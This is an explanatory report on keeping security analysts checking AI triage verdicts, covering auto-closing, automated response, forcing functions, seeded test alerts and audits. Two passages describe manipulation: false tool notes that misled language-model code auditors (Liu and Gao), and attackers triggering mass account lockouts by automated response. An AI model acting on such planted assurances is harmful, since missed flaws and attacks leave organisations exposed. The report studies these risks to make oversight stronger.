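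In the test on network attacks, overall F1 was 33.4 per cent with automation alone, 35.2 per cent with handover to an expert, and up to 96.2 per cent with joint investigation. The last figure is mostly an assumption, because Tariq and colleagues calculated it after deciding in advance that joint investigation would resolve 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent of the remaining cases. The small gain from handover may also reflect their set-up, since only about 1 per cent of the attacks were of types that the simulated expert could recognise and the AI could not. The data contained only attacks, so the test did not measure whether the system could tell an attack from a harmless event, which is the main task in triage.

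They also had copies of GPT-4 play three security analysts with different levels of experience, who discussed alerts with an AI collaborator. The best pairing scored 6 points out of 7 (85.7 per cent) on unseen attacks, where advising caution earned half a point. A system that called everything an attack would have scored 100 per cent on those seven attacks.

None of these studies tested working security analysts:

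| Study | What took the analysts' place |
|---|---|
| *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* | Fixed thresholds |
| Alves and colleagues | Nine synthetic fraud analysts |
| Mou and colleagues | Simulated experts, and recorded answers from three real image annotators |
| A²C | Assumed success rates, and GPT-4 in the role of analysts |

The strongest of these tests replayed real annotators' answers. The system improved accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points for the three people, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. However, the test used pictures of animals and vehicles rather than security alerts. Synthetic analysts are common partly because collecting people's decisions is expensive. For that reason, *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) provides a public fraud dataset with 50 synthetic analysts. Two studies of how to direct analysts' limited attention in security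 operations were also simulations, according to Ndichu and colleagues.

### Three ways to review the same mail

Microsoft's trial measured professional analysts, so its results allow a more realistic comparison. Take 1,000 reported emails, of which 118 are malicious, about the same share as in the trial's original sample. Assume that the agent has 80 per cent precision and recall. Bono says this is close to Microsoft's internal measurements, although the agent made no errors on the trial's own emails. The agent then divides the mail as follows:

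- Attacks flagged: 80% of 118 = 94.4
- All emails flagged: 94.4 / 0.8 = 118
- Harmless emails flagged: 118 − 94.4 = 23.6
- Attacks not flagged: 118 − 94.4 = 23.6
- Harmless emails not flagged: 882 − 23.6 = 858.4

In the first arrangement, analysts see only the flagged mail and the agent closes the rest. Analysts who saw a correct malicious verdict agreed with it 88 per cent of the time:

94.4 × 0.88 ≈ 83 attacks caught

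In the second arrangement, analysts also review the rest with the agent's verdict shown. In the trial, they caught 54 per cent of attacks with a wrong benign verdict and called 14 per cent of correctly cleared emails malicious:

23.6 × 0.54 ≈ 13 more attacks, or 96 in total

858.4 × 0.14 ≈ 120 false escalations

In the third arrangement, analysts review the rest verdict-blind, without seeing the agent's verdict or reasons. The control group, which saw no AI output, caught 83 per cent of the same kind of attack and called 35 per cent of the harmless emails malicious:

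23.6 × 0.83 ≈ 20 more attacks, or 103 in total

858.4 × 0.35 ≈ 300 false escalations

The table below also includes the false escalations from flagged mail and the reading time, assuming the trial's times per email are in minutes. The last row applies the control group's rates to all 1,000 emails.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught, of 118 | False escalations | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged mail only | 83 | 13 | 5.5 hours |
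| All mail, verdicts shown | 96 | 133 | 32 hours |
| All mail, the unflagged part verdict-blind | 103 | 313 | 41 hours |
| No AI | 97 | 312 | 39 hours |

These figures assume that analysts would perform as they did in the trial, so they may overstate the benefit of verdict-blind review. About one in 37 unflagged emails would be malicious, compared with one in five in the control group's queue, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Reviewers would also need to be unaware that the emails are unflagged, because knowing this would reveal the verdict. Each analyst saw only one attack labelled benign, so the estimate that verdict-blind review catches seven extra attacks is uncertain, with a plausible range of 3 to 11.

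### The case for auto-closing

In the worked example with 80 per cent recall, analysts would catch more than half of the 24 attacks the agent missed, even with its verdict shown. This does not support Bono's reason for recommending auto-closing, which is that analysts would mostly agree with the agent anyway.

Bono's trial was too small to show that auto-closing alerts is safe. Bono says the productivity gains come with no loss of protection, because recall with auto-closing was not significantly different from the control group's, but average recall was 0.70 with auto-closing and 0.79 without AI. After adjustment for analysts' experience, recall was 4 percentage points lower with auto-closing, with a rough 95 per cent confidence interval from about 15 points lower to 7 points higher. That interval is too wide to show that recall stayed within a narrow range of manual work, such as 3 percentage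 points, which Bono had set out to check.

A better argument for auto-closing is that review takes a lot of time. Suppose analysts cost $80 an hour and each false escalation takes another half hour, or $40. Reviewing the unflagged mail with verdicts shown would cost about $6,900, or $540 for each extra attack caught. Switching to verdict-blind review would cost another $7,900, or about $1,160 for each further attack caught. Auto-closing is therefore the cheapest choice if the average missed phishing email does less than $540 of damage. It may well do less, because the employee who reported the email was already suspicious of it. If the average damage is above $1,160, verdict-blind review is best.

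The answer also depends on the agent's accuracy. With 95 per cent recall and the same precision, it would miss only six attacks. Analysts who saw the verdicts would catch about three of those attacks, at roughly $2,150 per attack caught.

Auto-closing looks even better when analysts' time is the main constraint. Reviewing the flagged mail takes about 12 hours, including follow-up, and analysts find seven attacks an hour. Reviewing the unflagged mail with verdicts shown takes about 86 hours, and they find one attack every seven hours. A centre with five analysts has 30 productive hours a day, so it should finish the flagged mail first, then review the unflagged mail only if analysts would find less than one attack every seven hours in its other queues.

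A short-staffed centre could still give analysts the unflagged emails sent to people who can authorise payments, or the emails the agent was least confident about, and close the rest unread.

### Automatic response

Analysts also make mistakes with the mail that the agent flags. In the worked example, the agent flagged 94 attacks and 24 harmless emails. Analysts dismissed 11 of the attacks and cleared 11 of the harmless emails. If the centre quarantined all flagged mail without review, it would stop all 94 attacks, but the 11 harmless emails that analysts would have cleared would be held until somebody released them. That seems worthwhile, because releasing an email takes a few seconds.

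A simulation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) shows a similar trade-off. When analysts reviewed all alerts instead of 12 per cent of them, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6 to 0.7 per cent, but detection fell from 97.1 to 88.5 per cent. The loss follows from an assumption that analysts recognise 90 per cent of attacks, so their review can only remove some of the attacks the system had found.

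Other actions are harder to undo. A help desk can restore a locked account in minutes, but isolating the server that takes customers' orders may stop the business. Suppose an alert has probability p of being a real attack, D is the damage the attacker would do while the alert waits for an analyst, and W is the cost of acting wrongly. Acting at once is worthwhile if:

p × D > (1 − p) × W

Let D be $5,000. If wrongly locking the clerk's account costs $50, the AI should lock it whenever the probability of an attack is above 1 per cent. If wrongly isolating the order server costs $20,000, the AI should isolate it only when the probability is above 80 per cent.

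Supporters of automatic response emphasise the damage attackers can do while an alert waits for an analyst. Mohsin and colleagues argue that attackers often move faster than analysts can react. If the order server might be about to spread ransomware that would cause $500,000 of damage, isolating it is worthwhile even at a probability of 4 per cent, although doing so stops the business. Leaving every irreversible action to people is therefore too simple a rule, because waiting may also cause irreversible damage.

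Opponents of automated response worry that its decisions could be wrong or manipulated. *Humans and Automation* describes an engine that can either recommend a response to malicious traffic or carry it out itself, and its designers acknowledge that the second option removes people from the decision. In the SANS Institute paper *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, Fuchs (2026) asks whether centres that refuse AI assistance can survive. In another SANS paper, *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, Enriquez (2026) warns that attackers can manipulate automated response to disrupt a company, and calls for limits on what it may do.

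An attacker could, for example, enter wrong passwords for 500 accounts so that the AI locks them all. Each lock is easy to reverse, but at ten minutes per account the help desk would need about 83 hours to unlock them all. A centre can reduce this risk by limiting how many accounts the AI may lock in an hour and by requiring approval before it acts on important servers.

Delay can also make a reversible action final. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, includes held payments that go through if no analyst reviews them in time. Similarly, anyone can reopen a closed alert with a click, but Tsegai and colleagues point out that it may get no further review. Auto-closing deserves at least as much caution as a temporary lock, because a wrongly closed alert may go unnoticed for months, while the clerk will complain about a wrongly locked account within minutes.

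### What analysts prefer

In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts about whether humans or automation should handle tasks at two stages of incident response. The analysts favoured either entirely human or fully automated handling and showed little desire for anything in between. This preference fits poorly with schemes such as that of Mohsin and colleagues, in which three of the five levels fall between those extremes.

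The survey measured preferences, so it does not show that shared arrangements work badly. Analysts may dislike them because checking somebody else's answer is tedious, or because they would be blamed for the AI's mistakes. Some may worry about their jobs. In 15 interviews at a large financial organisation, Slavova and Zhauniarovich found that staff often did not use the AI tools available to them. The barriers included mistrust of AI, concern about job security and ineffective ways of giving feedback.

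In the worked example, the analysts' preference makes some economic sense. Auto-closing leaves the unflagged mail entirely to AI, and verdict-blind review leaves it entirely to people. Showing analysts the verdict shares the work between them and AI, but is the cheapest of the three options only if a missed attack costs between about $540 and $1,160. Different error rates would change that range, and a centre without the staff for verdict-blind review might still prefer to show verdicts.

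Preferences may also change with use, as they did at the university centre, where analysts were slow to take up the Companion but came to rely on it. The Companion gathers evidence and leaves the decision to analysts, which resembles the clear division that analysts in the survey wanted, but it also drafts a verdict. A design closer to their preference would supply only the evidence. Tilbury and Flowerday recommend introducing automation gradually, which would let a centre try such a design on one type of alert before extending it to others.

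## Procedures that keep analysts checking, and tests of whether they work

Analysts will often see an AI verdict while they judge an alert. Managers can change when the verdict appears, what is shown with it and how much time analysts have to review it. Researchers have tested some of these changes, but seldom on security analysts, so a centre also needs to test whether its own staff catch wrong verdicts.

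### Deciding before seeing the verdict

If an analyst must record a judgement on the Lisbon login before the AI's verdict appears, the verdict cannot influence that judgement. If the analyst and the AI then disagree, the analyst has a reason to look again. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, meaning a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes people think.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such procedures on 199 online workers in the United States. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal would contain fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Before seeing the suggestion, others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click to reveal it.

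| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three forcing devices helped people resist wrong suggestions, but people without AI still did much better on the same meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right (roughly 67 per cent correct, against 72 without forcing). The devices did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting.

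If the AI is wrong only once in 1,000 verdicts, however, a centre would have 999 chances to lose those five percentage points for every chance to gain 19. On these rough figures, and before counting analysts' time, forcing is worthwhile only if missing an attack is at least 260 times as harmful as rejecting a correct verdict. Under the earlier assumptions, it is 1,250 times as harmful. But the percentages come from a test about carbohydrates, so they should not be used to set policy for a security team.

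Forcing designs also fail in some settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thought, who may be the most likely to skip a check.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that these designs still explain only the machine's decision. An analyst who waits 30 seconds and then reads why the Lisbon login is probably VPN use has still not seen the arguments for a stolen password.

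Making analysts decide first can also use up the time that AI was meant to save, as it would at the university centre if they had to finish the manual work before seeing any output from the Companion. To limit this, a centre could require a first judgement on only one ticket in ten, or show analysts the evidence the AI has gathered but hide its conclusion until they have decided.

### Showing evidence without a conclusion

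In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that suggests which information to look at for an alert. It shows evidence for and against each possible classification but recommends none. In a study of 13 people who were not security analysts, accuracy rose by 21.1 per cent with the assistant, and each alert took 24 per cent less time.

This is encouraging because accuracy and speed both improved. But the comparison was with participants working without the assistant, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from leaving out a verdict. The assistant had also learned from simulated analysts. It worked best when it made all its suggestions at the start, but results were mixed when people exchanged suggestions with it.

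The evidence an AI presents can still steer an analyst towards the AI's conclusion. The assistant scored each piece of evidence by how strongly it moved a model towards a classification, so if a stolen password led the model to the wrong classification, the evidence presented would be misleading too. Hahn and colleagues also cite a study by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written by a language model alone often omitted critical details or contained errors. Analysts therefore need access to the original logs as well as the AI's selection.

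### When explanations raise or lower over-reliance

Most AI triage systems show a verdict and an explanation. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Such an explanation lowers c, the effort of a check, in the checking inequality.

For the Lisbon login, an analyst can check the explanation "the address is on the network team's current VPN list" in seconds if it links to the entry. Checking that "the login is consistent with the clerk's normal behaviour" could take as long as the whole investigation. An explanation of that kind may only make the verdict more persuasive.

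Medical research on AI explanations has had mixed results. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that explanations made people think longer when they disagreed with a model. It also cites studies in which explanations made serious errors harder to detect, possibly because they gave a false impression of rigour.

Ziadeh and Knoche found similar contradictions. Describing a model's training data and known biases reduced automation bias in some studies but had no effect in others. They also report that subject experts rely less on explanations of individual recommendations, because they can judge the raw data themselves, and care more about how the model works overall. A senior analyst may therefore gain more from a list of the AI's known weaknesses than from an explanation of each alert.

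### Studies of explanations in security work

There is little evidence from security operations. The deployed tool that Nyre-Yu and colleagues studied did not improve analysts' accuracy. Hahn and colleagues also cite Rastogi and colleagues, who found that generic explanation methods often fail analysts under time pressure because these analysts need short explanations they can act on.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation. The 24 participants, half security analysts and half graduate students, each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style.

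| Explanation style | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Reported workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with optional written reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The last two styles did not differ significantly in accuracy, but both beat written reasons alone, the format many triage agents use. Participants, especially novices, read written reasons quickly and sometimes accepted them uncritically.

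The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that any style was better than none. It also does not report separate results for wrong AI recommendations. People may have done better with some styles because they followed good advice more often. Rajhans treats a higher score on a trust questionnaire as better calibrated trust, but calibration depends on whether people trust the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor.

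**Stating uncertainty.** Showing only the AI's confidence gave the lowest accuracy in this comparison, and 42 per cent of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details. In *To Trust or to Think*, adding the AI's confidence to an explanation made no significant difference. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* reports large gains, but they came from a simulation without human participants. A note that the system found no VPN record for the Lisbon address would probably help more than "83 per cent confident", because it tells the analyst what to check.

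### Written reasons for closing an alert

A centre can also require analysts to write down why they are closing an alert. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 online participants an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

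The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and the what-if group accepted the most. The difference between them was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The results therefore only weakly support the abstract's claim that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance".

A second analysis, adjusted for participants' traits, probably supports the assumptions exercise too, although its reported results seem to contradict the first. As reported, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of a correct answer. The paper says this analysis predicted correct answers, but it most likely predicted mistakes, because it ranks all four groups in exactly the reverse order and also reverses which drafts were harder to judge.

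The what-if format did well in Rajhans's study, where the system told people what would change its verdict, and badly in this one, where they had to work it out themselves.

For triage, these results give weak support to a form where analysts record what the AI's verdict depends on and how they checked it. For example, an analyst would write "address on VPN list, confirmed with the network team" instead of just "benign, VPN", which doesn't show that anyone checked. If analysts can paste the AI's reasons into the form, many probably will. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a study in which 77 people used a language model containing planted misinformation. The most over-reliant users often copied whole paragraphs and did not first make sure they understood the task.

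A one-minute form for each of 200 alerts closed in a day would take more than three hours. The form for accepting a verdict should also take about as much effort as the one for escalating an alert, since Beck's experiment suggested that people avoid rejecting AI suggestions when that creates extra work.

### Second reviews, queue limits and rotation

A second analyst can review an alert verdict-blind, and without seeing the first analyst's decision. Take Bono's miss rates of 46 per cent with a wrong benign verdict and 17 per cent without AI. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, both would miss:

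0.46 × 0.17 ≈ 8% of the attacks

If the second reviewer also saw the verdict, the figure would be about 21 per cent. Both estimates are probably too low, because an email that fools one analyst is more likely to fool another. Second reviews also create more false escalations, so a centre might keep them for alerts where a wrong closure could do the most damage, such as those about accounts that can authorise payments.

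A queue limit protects the time available for each verdict. Five analysts with a combined 30 productive hours a day can review 150 verdicts at 12 minutes each. If 240 arrive, the other 90 stay open and are marked as unreviewed. The limit will not catch an attack among those 90, but the records will not wrongly show that somebody checked them. The evidence for a limit is indirect and comes from the pathologists, whose AI-induced errors became larger but no more frequent under time pressure.

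Rotation gives analysts a break from long runs of harmless alerts. An analyst might review verdicts in the morning, improve detection rules in the afternoon and spend an hour a week on practice cases without AI. That hour is about 3 per cent of a 30-hour productive week and could also help prevent skill loss. In the laboratory searches described earlier, short bursts with common targets and feedback helped people find rare targets but also caused more false alarms. This report has no comparable result for security teams that rotate.

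Warnings are easier to introduce than any of these procedures but seem to do less. Banstola and colleagues briefed analysts on the Companion's limits and told them to treat its output as support for their own decisions. This is sensible, but knowing the agent's error rates did not protect Bono's participants. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a study in which a warning made people trust AI less but did not reduce how much its false statements influenced their reasoning.

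In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe a similar example from driving, the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. They argue that an organisation's procedures and training also affect over-reliance, and that organisations should update them when the technology changes. They contrast the US Army, which favoured the machine's judgement when using the Patriot missile system, with the US Navy, which favoured the operator's when using the AEGIS system.

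### A second AI as the checker

A second AI could review every verdict without getting tired, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first system misses 10 of 100 attacks and the second catches 90 per cent of the attacks it checks. If their errors are independent, one attack gets past both on average. But if five of the ten misses came from an outdated VPN list that both systems use, the second system also misses those five, plus 10 per cent of the other five, so 5.5 attacks get through on average.

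Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, show how readily language models accept such information. They asked models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. Some notes were deliberately false, either describing a safety check that the code did not have (a false assurance) or listing an existing check as missing (a false alarm). One false assurance cited a check on line 12, where there was none.

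The study covered 11 model configurations from four vendors. In five configurations, false assurances significantly reduced the detection of real flaws, by 11 to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80 per cent of false alarms but only 28 per cent of false assurances. Models seem more likely to look for a check when a note says it is missing than when a note says it exists.

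When asked in a separate test, deepseek-chat refuted 76 per cent of the false claims in the assurances and 79 per cent of those in the alarms. Its main problem during the audits was therefore that it did not check the claims.

In triage, a false assurance might be a label such as "known VPN address" or "malware blocked". If two AI systems both accept the label, their agreement adds little evidence that the alert is harmless. Choosing systems from different vendors may not help, because models from all four vendors were susceptible to false assurances to some degree. Liu and Gao tested code audits, using notes they had written for the purpose, and did not have one AI check another. Their preprint therefore shows how a shared error could arise, but not how often it would happen in a security operations centre.

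They also tried to fix the problem. Asking a model to treat assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 percentage points on the first set of code, but by only about 7 on a fresh set, where the gain was not significant. Using a separate request to check every claim against the code, then showing the model the refuted claims, worked better. In a test planned in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate when it was given false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent. A second model improved from 78 to 84 per cent, which could be chance. The method doubles the number of requests.

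Tsegai's agents, by contrast, often did worse when they reviewed their own verdicts, because they reinterpreted evidence they already had. The difference suggests that an AI checker works better when it has specific claims to test and a separate source to test them against. For the Lisbon login, the checker could search the VPN server's connection records instead of the list the first system relied on.

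A centre should then test both systems together on cases with known answers. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports a test of a single agent on such cases, in which the agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases. The agent detected 99.3 per cent of password-guessing attacks but cleared only 61 per cent of the harmless cases in that category. If two agents each had scores like these, their separate scores would not show whether they missed the same 14 attacks or entirely different ones.

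### Why agreement, overrides and speed reveal so little

When an AI is usually right, analysts who check its verdicts agree with it almost as often as analysts who never check. Suppose one verdict in 200 is wrong. An analyst who accepts every correct verdict and catches 80 per cent of the errors agrees with the AI 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for an analyst who approves everything.

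Over 500 verdicts, the careful analyst would overrule the AI about twice on average. In about 13 per cent of such runs, though, they would never overrule it, because few errors came up or they missed the ones that did. Setting a target for overrides would not solve the problem, because analysts could meet it by rejecting verdicts at random.

The time an analyst spends on an alert is no clearer a sign of scrutiny, although an approval after two seconds is good evidence that nobody looked. An expert can close an alert quickly because one log entry settles it, while a slow analyst may be on the phone about something else. Even an approval after two minutes is poor evidence that somebody checked, since Bono's participants spent nearly two minutes on the average harmless email and still missed many planted attacks.

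A better measure is the catch rate:

catch rate = wrong verdicts rejected / wrong verdicts reviewed

To calculate it, a centre must know which verdicts are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an example, a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

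| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating, correct suggestion | Correct rating, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The overall agreement rate would not have shown the difference between the groups. Even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. But the study did not compare these results with unaided readings, so some of those mammograms may have been difficult to rate anyway.

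### Running seeded test alerts

A seeded test alert is an alert with a known right answer, placed in the queue to test the reviewer or the AI. Many airports use a similar method for X-ray screening, with software that inserts images of fake weapons into scans of real bags. A security operations centre could run its tests as follows:

1. A small test team rebuilds a past attack using test accounts and machines. Two senior analysts confirm that the logs contain enough evidence to detect it.
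2. The team gives the alert a wrong benign verdict, with reasons taken from a similar harmless case, as Bono did.
3. Software adds the alert to the queue at an ordinary time and in the usual format.
4. A controller on each shift holds a list of the test alerts. If an analyst escalates one, the controller checks its identifier and stops it before it wakes an engineer, alarms a client or triggers an automatic response.
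5. The analyst learns that it was a test immediately after deciding, and sees any evidence they missed.
6. The team removes the alert from performance figures and AI training data.

The controller needs to check the identifier, because someone might dismiss a real attack during a test as part of the exercise. The team should suspend testing during a serious incident.

Some seeded alerts should be harmless, with correct benign verdicts, because an analyst who escalates everything will have a perfect catch rate. Others should reach analysts without a verdict. If analysts catch 85 per cent of attacks without a verdict and 55 per cent with a wrong one, the wrong verdicts are probably misleading them. If they catch 55 per cent either way, they need better evidence or training.

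Reviewing ten test alerts a week at 12 minutes each would take only two of a five-person team's 150 productive hours. If each test also takes an hour to prepare, the total is 12 hours, or 8 per cent of the team's time. After eight weeks the team would have reviewed 80 test alerts, about the number needed for each measurement to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 60 per cent.

That sample is too small to rank individuals. If the team catches 64 of 80, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its catch rate is about 70 to 87 per cent. For one analyst who catches 13 of 16, it is about 57 to 93 per cent. Managers who used such scores to discipline staff would mostly be responding to chance differences, and would give analysts a reason to escalate anything that looked like a test.

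Telling staff in advance that there will be tests, but not when, should make the tests feel less like a trap. Sharing team results and using mistakes for training may help too. Testing can also change how much analysts trust the AI. If a team reviews 750 verdicts a week and one in 1,000 is wrong, it would see a real error less than once a week on average. Adding ten wrong test verdicts a week would make the AI's error rate appear more than ten times higher than it is. Analysts would probably check more carefully, which is partly the purpose, but they might also reject more correct verdicts. The catch rate measured during testing may therefore be higher than it would be without the tests.

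### Auditing alerts that nobody reads

When the AI closes alerts automatically, a centre can reopen a random sample and investigate them from scratch. If a share r of closed alerts are attacks, the chance of finding none in n samples is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that fewer than one closed alert in 1,000 is an attack, a centre therefore has to check a sample of about 3,000 closed alerts and find no attacks. If it finds one, it has to check considerably more.

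| Missed attacks in the sample | Samples needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Time at 18 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | Over 5 months |
| 1 | About 4,740 | Nearly 9 months |
| 2 | About 6,300 | Over 11 months |

If each sample takes 20 minutes, 18 a day will take up all six of one analyst's productive hours. The calculation is also valid only if the system stays the same throughout. If the vendor installs a new model in the fourth month, the earlier samples no longer represent the system in use.

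Auditors miss attacks too. If they recognise only 54 per cent of the attacks in their sample, finding none in 3,000 alerts shows only that attacks make up fewer than about 1 in 540 of the alerts the AI closed. A centre can estimate its auditors' catch rate by seeding the sample with test alerts. Auditors should work without seeing the AI's verdict or knowing that it closed the alert.

More seriously, the AI could pass this audit while missing every attack. At the Illinois centre, about one alert in 10,000 was connected with a successful attack. If a system closed every alert there, a random sample of 3,000 closed alerts would contain none connected with a successful attack about 74 per cent of the time. The audit puts an upper limit on the share of closed alerts that are attacks, but does not measure the share of attacks that the system closes.

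**Simulated attacks.** A centre can measure the share of attacks that the system misses by having its own staff or an outside team imitate attackers on the live network, using test accounts and keeping within agreed limits. These exercises also test the stages before triage, and can reveal that somebody disabled the rule that should have raised the alert. If the centre detects all of 60 independent simulated attacks, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/60, or 5 per cent. That figure applies only to the kinds of attack the team imitated, and real attackers may use others.

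**Risk-weighted sampling.** The centre can also check more of the closures where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 10 per cent of closed alerts involve accounts that can authorise payments. A random sample of 3,000 closed alerts will contain about 300 of them, enough to show an error rate below 1 in 100 for that group. If the centre takes half its sample from the group, it will have 1,500, enough to show a rate below 1 in 500.

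The drawback is less certainty about the other closed alerts. With only 1,500 samples from the other 90 per cent of closures, the upper limit for all closed alerts rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 550. The centre must also weight the results by the true size of each group, or the high-risk accounts will distort the overall estimate. It should keep some random samples from every category, because an attacker may choose an account that nobody considered important.

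### What law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of this bias and override their output. Organisations using the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

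Ordinary alert triage probably falls outside these rules. The high-risk category includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A triage system might count as high-risk if an employer also used it to monitor and evaluate staff, for instance by scoring employees' behaviour to find insider threats.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Locking the clerk's account for ten minutes probably would not have such an effect, but suspending the clerk because of an AI verdict might. Under guidance that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The restriction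 would therefore still apply to such a decision if an analyst approved the AI's verdict without examining it.

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that organisations define, assess and document human oversight. The framework covers AI systems in general, including those used for triage.

The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity covers many organisations in sectors such as energy and health, as well as managed security providers. They must have measures for handling incidents and procedures for assessing whether their security measures work. The directive does not set a catch rate or require seeded test alerts, but a centre could use the results of such tests as evidence that its human review works.
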